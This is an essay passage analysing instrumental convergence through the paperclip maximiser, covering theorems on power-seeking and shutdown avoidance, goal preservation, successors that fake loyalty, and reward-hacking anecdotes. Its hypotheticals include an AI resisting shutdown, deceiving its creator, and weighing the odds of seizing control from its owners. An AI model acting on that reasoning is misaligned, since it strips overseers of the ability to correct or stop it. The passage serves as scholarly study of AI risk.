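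A growing factory is worth protecting even more. If the 100-year example includes a 2% yearly chance of destruction, the maximiser does best to switch to production slightly earlier, with about 11 years left, and expects about 12,200 units per unit of starting capacity. At a 1% yearly risk it expects about 31,400, so it would give up as much as 61% of its starting capacity to cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The reduction is worth this much because the maximiser has to survive almost 90 years before it makes its first paperclip. Its chance of surviving 90 years is about 17% at a 2% risk and 41% at a 1% risk.

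Vaniver included existential risk among the things a general mind would have to care about. The maximiser does care about such risks, but only to its own project. It would care about an asteroid that would destroy the factory, but might not care about a disease that killed every human and left the machines running. People who might switch it off are part of the 2%.

The paperclip maximiser might not always protect itself. If another machine could make twice as many paperclips with the same resources, the maximiser would hand over the factory and let itself be scrapped. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily copy themselves and change bodies, so the survival of a particular machine may matter less to them than keeping their final goals.

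### The same means for other ends

If the factory calculated digits of pi or made malaria vaccines instead of paperclips, an agent that cared only about total output would still reinvest until year 90 and still spend resources to reduce the risk. This is the basic idea of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Omohundro (2007) made an early version of the claim in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, predicting that self-improving systems would have drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argued that goal-seeking systems would model their own workings and improve themselves, and would then clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. He argued that they would also protect themselves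 from harm, gather resources and use them efficiently. His opening example is a chess-playing robot, which he thinks would be dangerous without special precautions, even though its goal of winning at chess sounds harmless.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this reasoning to the agent's own design. An agent would divide hardware among its sense organs, computation among its processes and effort among mathematical theorems according to how much each contributes to its expected utility. Eventually it would redesign itself completely, which would require precise models of its current design and its utility function. Self-knowledge is therefore another means to an end, though many people would see it as a sign of a mind with rich concerns of its own.

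Bostrom's list is much like Omohundro's, but Bostrom describes more cases in which the reasons for pursuing a listed goal no longer apply. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may leave a technology undeveloped because it takes too many resources or might threaten the agent's own stability. If competitors have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. An agent with one final goal could work out all these exceptions for itself, by the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks that usually leads it to pursue the listed goals.

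*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison is good, but it also shows where people could disagree, because drivers stop filling up when the tank is full and hardly any try to seize control of the fuel supply.

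### The theorem about shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the claim. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

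They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

- $s$ is the state.
- $R$ is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy can expect from state $s$ onward.
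- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later compared with reward now. At values close to 1, the agent is very patient.

The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave, so the agent's power there is $\tfrac12$, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is $\tfrac23$, the expected value of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, it is $\tfrac34$.

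The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state or cycle of states they end up in matters. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is "off", and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning the same ten rewards to the ten states, "off" gets the highest reward in a tenth of cases. In the rest, an optimal agent avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Their proof uses the fact that when one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, every reward function that favours the smaller set has a counterpart, with some rewards swapped, that favours the larger. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes and one who dies reaches only "game over". Most reward functions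 therefore make it optimal to avoid dying, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

The theorem also applies to very narrow goals, so it bears on the dispute about varied goals. A reward of 1 for settling in one state and 0 for all the others is about as narrow as a goal can be. The example has ten such goals, and nine of them give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

The theorem makes strong assumptions, however. The number of states is finite, the agent sees the whole state and its policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks the agent often can't see the whole state and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also stress that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. "Most" counts every way of assigning the rewards to states equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem also doesn't imply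 that gaining power is always the best way to reach a goal. In one small environment, a route with power of $\tfrac34$ is better for only a third of reward functions, and a route with power of $\tfrac23$ is better for the rest, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the decision-maker is optimal. It requires only that someone can redirect the decision-maker toward different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward function. Any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies, even a quite poor one. This makes the result more relevant to systems that people could build, but it still applies only to most settings of the parameter, which may not include the one a developer picks.

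### Do random desires favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a similar question using a different method and reaches a weaker conclusion. He imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are random, in that the value she gives each way the world might turn out is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average in every case. He then asks which choices Sia is likely to make.

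An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Biases appear only when there are more than two. One is toward options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many outcomes, its expected value averages their random values and tends to be near the middle. An option with one certain outcome is more often extremely good or extremely bad, and so more often the best available. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires and another toward choices that leave more choices later. He finds none toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that creating superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

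One objection is that comparing options two at a time can miss what most good plans have in common. Suppose Sia could pursue any of a hundred distant aims, and 99 of them require her to build a power station first. Even if the plans for all hundred aims are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 99% chance that her favourite begins with building the power station.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow partly accepted this in reply to critics of a draft. An early choice that opens up more later choices is favored because more plans contain it, but disfavored because it leaves more to chance. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case. He added that because he was using standard expected utility theory, critics should object to his probability distribution over Sia's desires and say which one they would use instead.

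This is a fair challenge to claims about what most possible agents would do. But the paperclip maximiser's desires follow a simple pattern, since it prefers any world with more paperclips to any world with fewer. Assigning values to possible worlds at random would almost never produce an agent that cares about a quantity in this way. More factories would give such an agent more of what it wants, and we can calculate what it should do without averaging over other agents. So Gallow's results weaken a general forecast about unknown goals more than they weaken the case that this one goal would lead to planning and self-protection.

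### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power is useful for a wide range of goals, the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that only the third is enough for the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence, and that neither the usual informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts Gallow's similar distinction between power being useful to agents and agents seeking it.

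Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it. However, it depends on the agent having other values to weigh against the money, and a paperclip maximiser has none. Its main reason not to pursue something useful is that trying could leave it with fewer paperclips. Suppose that, in the factory with a 2% yearly risk, seizing control from the owners would cut the risk to 1%, but a failed attempt would mean immediate destruction. The maximiser compares 50 units for certain with 100 units times the chance of success. It tries if it thinks it is more likely than not to succeed, and otherwise it stays obedient. Thorstad's objection is therefore much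 stronger against predictions about AI systems with mixed motives than against the thought experiment.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents with goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand too much about human aims to make mistakes of this kind on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

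This is weak evidence, since what a model says about an imagined case may not predict what it would do with real power. The answer is also hard to apply to agents with one goal. GPT-4o gave saving lives and avoiding harm as its reasons for refusing, so it didn't reason as an agent whose only goal was speed. If anything, Thorstad's example suggests that trained systems may have several concerns at once. That is relevant to how likely an AI with one goal is, but it doesn't show that such an AI would plan badly.

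### When an agent has no reason to look ahead

The reasons for planning and self-protection depend on the goal, and some goals don't supply them.

A short time horizon removes most of these behaviors. With ten years or less, the factory owner in the example makes paperclips from the first day instead of expanding the factory first. Impatience can have the same effect without any end date. If the agent values paperclips 12% less for each year it has to wait, a factory that grows by 10% a year isn't worth expanding. In the model used by Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about the next step ($\gamma = 0$) has no tendency to keep its options open for later. But impatience doesn't always prevent expansion. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts the future also discounts the resources it will use to launch a probe in a hundred million years. Whether the probe is worth launching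 depends mainly on the delay between using those resources and benefiting from the probe.

Goals that an agent can complete are less safe than they look. If an agent wants one usable paperclip by Friday, nothing it does after Friday can help, so it has no reason to survive past then. Without a deadline, it might carry on. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 that meet the specification, so it could go on checking. Suppose it is 99% sure, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The second check raises its certainty only from 99.9% to 99.99%, but an expected utility maximiser with no other goal will take even that tiny gain, and will keep gathering resources for more checks. This happens only if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. A slight preference for using less electricity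 would eventually stop it, and so would a rule that 99% certainty is enough.

Some goals conflict with the usual means of achieving goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Both are single goals, so a narrow goal doesn't by itself make an agent seek to expand. The goals that lead to unlimited growth are those for which more is always better and future results matter.

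### AIXI and death

The most surprising exception concerns AIXI, the incomputable ideal agent that maximises reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses about the world may stop producing output. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next perceptions can therefore add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it perceives nothing more and takes no further actions:

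$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ is the action the agent is considering, and $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability that its next perception is $e$. If the probabilities of all possible next perceptions add up to 0.97, the missing 3% is the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter later make clear that this is one interpretation of the missing probability.

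A dead agent collects no more reward, so death is worth exactly zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, and the agent avoids it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, they lie between −1 and 0, and death is at least as good as any other outcome. An agent that expected 0.6 at each step now expects −0.4, so it prefers to die. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent like this does, but here it does because the value of staying alive changes while the value of death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues prove both results for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. When all rewards are positive, it will not take an action that means certain death if a rewarding alternative exists, and when all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

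So a highly intelligent agent with one goal need not want to survive. The same agent, with the same ranking of everything it might experience while alive, can protect or destroy itself depending on where its designer sets zero on the reward scale. This undermines the idea that general intelligence must include care for one's own survival. But it applies to an agent whose goal is its own stream of reward, which ends when the agent does. A paperclip maximiser would count the paperclips that exist after its death, so it would choose death only if that led to more of them.

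Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would bring its own dangers, and that it would be difficult to design a reasonably safe way for it to end itself.

They also find that AIXI becomes careless. It can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Suppose it starts out thinking that an activity is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death each time. After surviving 20 rounds, it thinks there is only about an 11% chance that the activity is dangerous, even if it is. Over unlimited time, its estimate of the risk in what it is actually doing falls to zero. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill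 it.

Many animals avoid heights without ever having fallen, and an agent that had to learn every danger from its own experience would be at a serious disadvantage. This gives some support to the view that self-protection needs more than a goal and a good method of learning. But the agent could need more knowledge rather than a second final goal. A paperclip maximiser that had watched other machines fall off cliffs, or had read about it, could work out that a fall would damage it and reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

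## Whether a simple goal survives reflection and self-improvement

A paperclip maximiser has good reasons to plan ahead and protect itself only as long as it wants paperclips. In the 2012 thread, davidad gave two arguments that a very intelligent machine would stop wanting them. One is about a machine that edits its own mind, and the other is about a machine that builds better versions of itself.

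### Removing the compulsion

davidad made the self-modification argument in half a sentence, in a comment he no longer endorses. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone gives a superintelligence a compulsion to make paperclips.
2. The superintelligence can change any part of its own mind, including the compulsion.
3. The compulsion gets in the way of other things it wants.
4. So it removes the compulsion.

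davidad didn't state step 3, but the argument needs it. A smoker who takes a pill to end her cravings does so because she also wants to live longer and save money. A machine with several goals might likewise get rid of one that interferes with the others. But JGWeissman had in mind a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips, and such a machine wants nothing else that the goal could interfere with.

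A machine like that would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. In the 100-year factory example, a maximiser that deleted its goal in year 60 would probably never make a paperclip. So it leaves the goal alone and has a strong reason to guard it against accidents and people who want to change it. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since a capable agent changes its instrumental goals all the time as it learns.

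Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Other agents may refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it will keep its promises. It might then adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them check.
- Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- One of its final goals may be about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion.
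- Part of its utility function may take up a lot of storage and almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

A paperclip maximiser surrounded by powerful and suspicious neighbours might adopt promise-keeping as a second final goal because doing so would help it make paperclips. This possibility gives some support to defenders of varied goals. However, complex goals take more storage, which gives an agent a reason to simplify them.

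The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) gives a more dramatic case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that this may depend on how the agent makes decisions, because functional decision theory, a controversial proposal partly motivated by blackmail of this kind, seems to recommend refusing. If the maximiser does give up its goal, it does so because of the threat, not because it has found anything wrong with paperclips.

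### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Some philosophers doubt that an agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to pursue any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She worked toward the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never irrational about the means to her goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis relies only on that kind of rationality.

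The obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew her choice would prevent it. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan answered that the failure doesn't matter to Marian once she no longer has the goal.

A commenter in that discussion showed what is at stake by writing down two ways of valuing the future:

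$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is the agent's goal now, and $V_t$ is the goal it will have at time $t$. An agent using the left formula judges the whole future by its present goal, while one using the right formula judges each moment by the goal it will have then.

Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, and its goal gives it one point per paperclip. It could instead swap that goal for one that gives 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. The left-hand formula values keeping the goal at 100 points and swapping it at zero. The right-hand formula values swapping at 10,000 points, so the machine swaps immediately. The commenter found agents that follow the right-hand formula strange, and knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that doesn't care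 whether its goals change.

Southan said in the same discussion that the paper assumes neither formula and doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals. It claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid such changes. Southan also found it plausible that AIs will protect their preferences for other reasons, for example because developers build them to resemble humans in this respect.

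The paperclip maximiser uses the left-hand formula by definition, because it counts the paperclips in each outcome regardless of what it will want by then. So the timing problem gives no reason to think it would abandon its goal. But we can't conclude that an AI will be like this just because it is rational. Developers might build one that pursues paperclips today and doesn't mind wanting cakes tomorrow, and it could still be very good at making paperclips today.

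*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, something that helps with one may not help with all of them taken together, so we can't infer that the agent will pursue it without knowing what else it wants and how much. The same is true of keeping a goal. A man who loves both poker and his family might be glad to lose his interest in poker. A machine with one final goal has no other goal to weigh against it, so of all the agents in this debate it has the clearest reason to keep its goal unchanged.

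### Can a maximiser trust its successors?

davidad's argument about successors is more careful:

1. A smart paperclip maximiser realises that it may not be the smartest one possible, and that a different design might make more paperclips.
2. It can find out only by creating modified versions of itself and seeing what they come up with.
3. A modified version might no longer want paperclips and might only pretend to, in order to win its creator's approval.
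4. So the maximiser had better not take the risk.
5. A group of AIs that evolves faster then defeats it.
6. So there are no smart paperclip maximisers.

Step 2 is too strong, because a machine can also improve by learning more, buying faster hardware or building tools without goals of their own, such as a better program for designing furnaces. But let's grant that the largest improvements require a new mind.

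An expected utility maximiser would weigh the risk of betrayal, rather than treat any risk as a reason to hold back, as step 4 does. Suppose a successor would make twice as many paperclips if it is loyal and none if it isn't. The maximiser should create it if the chance of loyalty is above 50%. Now suppose the rivals from step 5 have an 80% chance of destroying a maximiser that holds back, while a successor could keep up with them. Holding back is then worth a fifth of what it was, so any chance of loyalty above 10% is enough. The threat from rivals is therefore a reason to create the successor, although the argument uses it as the penalty for holding back.

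The argument still has a difficulty, because the maximiser has to repeat the bet with each new generation. If every generation doubles output and has a 90% chance of loyalty, each bet multiplies expected output by 1.8, so a loyal successor will always bet again. After 50 generations, the chance that the system in charge still wants paperclips is about 0.5%. So davidad could be right that smart paperclip maximisers don't last, though for nearly the opposite reason to his, since this maximiser loses its goal by gambling on successors that may not share it.

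The result depends on how well a maximiser can check its successors. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal to the goal, the goal has about a 95% chance of surviving all 50 generations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes goal preservation as making sure that future versions of an agent pursue the same goals, but an agent that wants to do this may be unable to. A machine that keeps its utility function in a separate component can copy that component exactly, but it still has to make sure that its successor interprets the function in the same way and acts on it. If goals are spread throughout a mind, as davidad thought they are in humans, checking could be extremely hard. His argument about successors is therefore strongest if he was also right that intelligence and goals can't be separated.

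However, the argument applies to any goal, not only to making paperclips. A machine with twenty goals also risks building successors that don't share them, and it has more goals to preserve. If each goal has an independent 99% chance of surviving a redesign, the chance that all twenty survive is only about 82%. Losing one of twenty goals may be less disastrous than losing the only one, but the machine still has a reason to hesitate before redesigning itself.

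The rivals in step 5 have the same problem unless they don't mind how their descendants turn out, in which case competition would favour whatever spreads fastest. XiXiDu summed up davidad's expectation as a society of paperclip maximisers whose offspring drift away from paperclips and evolve complex values, and davidad said he couldn't have put it better himself. The risk of disloyal successors is a reason to expect drift, but it doesn't show that the new values would be complex.

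### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

So far the maximiser has changed its goal only by accident, under threat or as part of a bargain. Many people instead expect that a mind clever enough to take over the world would think about paperclips and see that they aren't worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this into an objection to the standard argument for existential risk from AI. As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Müller and Cannon take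 this to include reflecting on one's goals, so they use the term more broadly than Legg and Hutter do. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the claim that we would lose control looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it has a power supply and that its opponents can take bribes.

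Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous AI would have to be like the general. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could work out these things but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

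Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses: the machine may be able to consider it, or to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as the claim that the moon consists of green cheese. If "more important" means more important for winning at Go, then the claim that something is more important than winning at Go is false, and a very intelligent player will see that.

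An agent reflecting on its goals needs a standard to judge them by. A paperclip maximiser that asked whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would judge that, too, by how many paperclips would result. Häggström concludes that a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so, but would rarely revise them outside special cases such as the ultimatum.

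The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. One could explain away any change of goal this way. We can use his answer to describe a machine that changes its mind about paperclips, but not to predict whether the machines people build will do so.

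When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers of LessWrong, one critic defended the Go player with a thought experiment. You are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. The prisoners will go free if white wins a particular game of Go, and suffer forever otherwise. You would readily bribe the character playing black, and you would do a great deal to avoid being switched off. You would keep a promise to one of the characters only if your reputation was useful. You could consider every moral thought on the list, and you would reject most of them. This does a lot to answer the charge of arbitrariness, but the person in the story is playing for the sake of people they love. The story therefore shows how a thoughtful mind could act as if only Go mattered, without showing that such a mind could care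 about nothing else.

Another critic offered the cut-down version of AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, as a superintelligence whose goal never changes. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that a system could do so and still keep them. That is fair, but AIXI undermines the other half of the dilemma. It considers every computable environment, not just the game board, and would bribe an opponent if that brought more reward. At least in theory, an agent can take a very wide view of its situation without ever questioning its goal.

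Müller and Cannon also concede that they have no theory of goals, and that perhaps some goal has to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. They end their paper by accepting that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

### What reflection would have to discover

The idea that a highly intelligent AI would reject a goal like making paperclips is most plausible if moral realism is right and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some moral realists argue that an AI able to take over the world would need to know a great deal of mathematics and logic, which can't be learned by observation alone, and that the same general ability would lead it to moral truths, such as that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet people have used reason to overcome many of the instincts it gave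 them.

Häggström points out that this needs three separate claims:

- Moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination of these three claims the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three. If each independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 22%. Häggström doubts the combination but doesn't rule it out, and he accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

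The claim about motivation is probably the hardest to defend. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a paperclip maximiser could know that killing people is wrong and still have no desire to avoid it. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, however. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he writes, an agent might have standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength" to outweigh them. It might also have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires.

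Critics of this answer reply that developers train a system and see what desires result, rather than installing desires of a chosen strength. A mind that understood what happiness is like, they argue, might lose interest in paperclips. This is a reasonable doubt about what training will produce, but Bostrom claims only that the combination is possible, and overriding desires are enough to make it so.

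Müller and Cannon don't say that they are moral realists, though Häggström thinks their whole paper implies it. They consider rescuing the standard argument by assuming either that no goal is better than any other or that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. They think anyone who relies on either assumption should state and defend it. This seems right, but their own side has assumptions to defend too. People revise their goals, which shows that reflection can change what someone pursues, but not that it leads every mind to the same goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and philosophers dispute whether practical rationality involves anything more.

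Human examples don't settle the matter. In 2012, davidad himself said that the strongest argument for worrying about AI was the existence of highly intelligent but deranged people, such as the Unabomber, a mathematician who mailed bombs. One of Müller and Cannon's critics imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Each might drop many confused beliefs and still prefer their own country, because the preference came from where they were born rather than from an argument.

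Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. The disagreement is then about where the point can come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it can rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it can rest only at the goal that true morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, which may or may not include maximising paperclips. A moderate number seems at least as plausible as the extremes, and nobody has shown that the resting places would be complex. "Maximise pleasure" is a candidate for the moral truth, and it is about as simple as "maximise paperclips".

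### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent that is determined to keep its goal can still lose track of what the goal means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Before it can plan, it has to decide what its old goal means in the new model.

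de Blanc proposes a way to translate. For each state $s$ in the new model, a function $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $r$ in the old one. The agent then values the new state by averaging its old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

To find $\phi$, a program searches for translations between the two models, in both directions, that let each model reproduce as closely as possible the other's predictions about what actions will do and what the agent will observe.

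He tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the places in between look the same. It then learns there are five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends almost perfectly and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

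With the same numbers, if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the translation would give that place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5, though nothing in the original goal made the middle half as good. This goal is as simple as reaching the end of the corridor, but the latter translates cleanly because the agent can recognise the end in either model. de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

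How well a paperclip maximiser's goal survives a revolution in physics depends on how the goal defines paperclips. A definition in terms of atoms might not survive, but one based on what paperclips do probably would, much as people went on wanting chairs after quantum mechanics. A machine with many goals has to translate all of them into the new physics, but if one translation fails, it can still act on the others. A maximiser that can no longer tell what counts as a paperclip has no other goal to pursue.

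An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because the possible inputs stay the same however its theories change. Maximizing reward, rather than making paperclips, is therefore the simple goal most likely to survive every change in an agent's beliefs. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world rather than the agent's inputs.

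## Whether learning to be general requires several drives

In the thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser already has its goal. In practice, developers train an AI system and then find out what it has learned to do. A single-minded general intelligence might be possible in principle, and might even keep its goal, but developers might never produce one if training for general ability always gave a system several goals.

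The number of tasks a system meets in training, the number of drives it has while it learns, and the number of final goals it ends up with can differ. A drive here is a signal that the learning process treats as good in itself, such as relief from hunger. A child who studies ten subjects only to please her parents has ten tasks and one drive, and if she comes to love chemistry along the way, she finishes with a final goal that nobody gave her. Vaniver's claim was about final goals, so evidence about tasks or drives supports it only if there is some reason to think that varied tasks or drives would lead to varied final goals.

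### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for a single drive. It suggests that we can understand intelligence, and all the abilities that go with it, as serving to maximise reward. In a real forest, a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry would have to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to follow conversations to predict messes, and would do better if it could persuade children to make fewer.

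Silver and colleagues' most extreme example is an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. Such an agent might need to understand tides, use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, talk people into helping and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. All this variety comes from the environment. In an empty room with a lever that dispenses pebbles, the same agent would learn only to press the lever. They therefore expect many different rewards to lead to general intelligence, and they use the word "orthogonal" to suggest that intelligence can often develop whatever the goal is. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is about which minds could exist rather than how minds learn.

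They also argue that a general agent may not need to train on many separate goals, because one long life in a complicated world may already contain enough variety. An animal, for example, has to forage, fight and flee at different times to serve the same reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the four researchers, returned to the theme in *The Era of Experience* (2025), where they argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human data.

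Silver and colleagues present all this as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how fast such an agent would learn, and they accept that one can construct environments in which it fails to learn. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and complains that its proponents keep asserting it instead of giving specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, dismisses it as "reductio ad lucrum". The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because one can think of some reward that almost any ability serves. But the hypothesis also predicts that a great many ordinary rewards would produce much the same abilities, which people could test.

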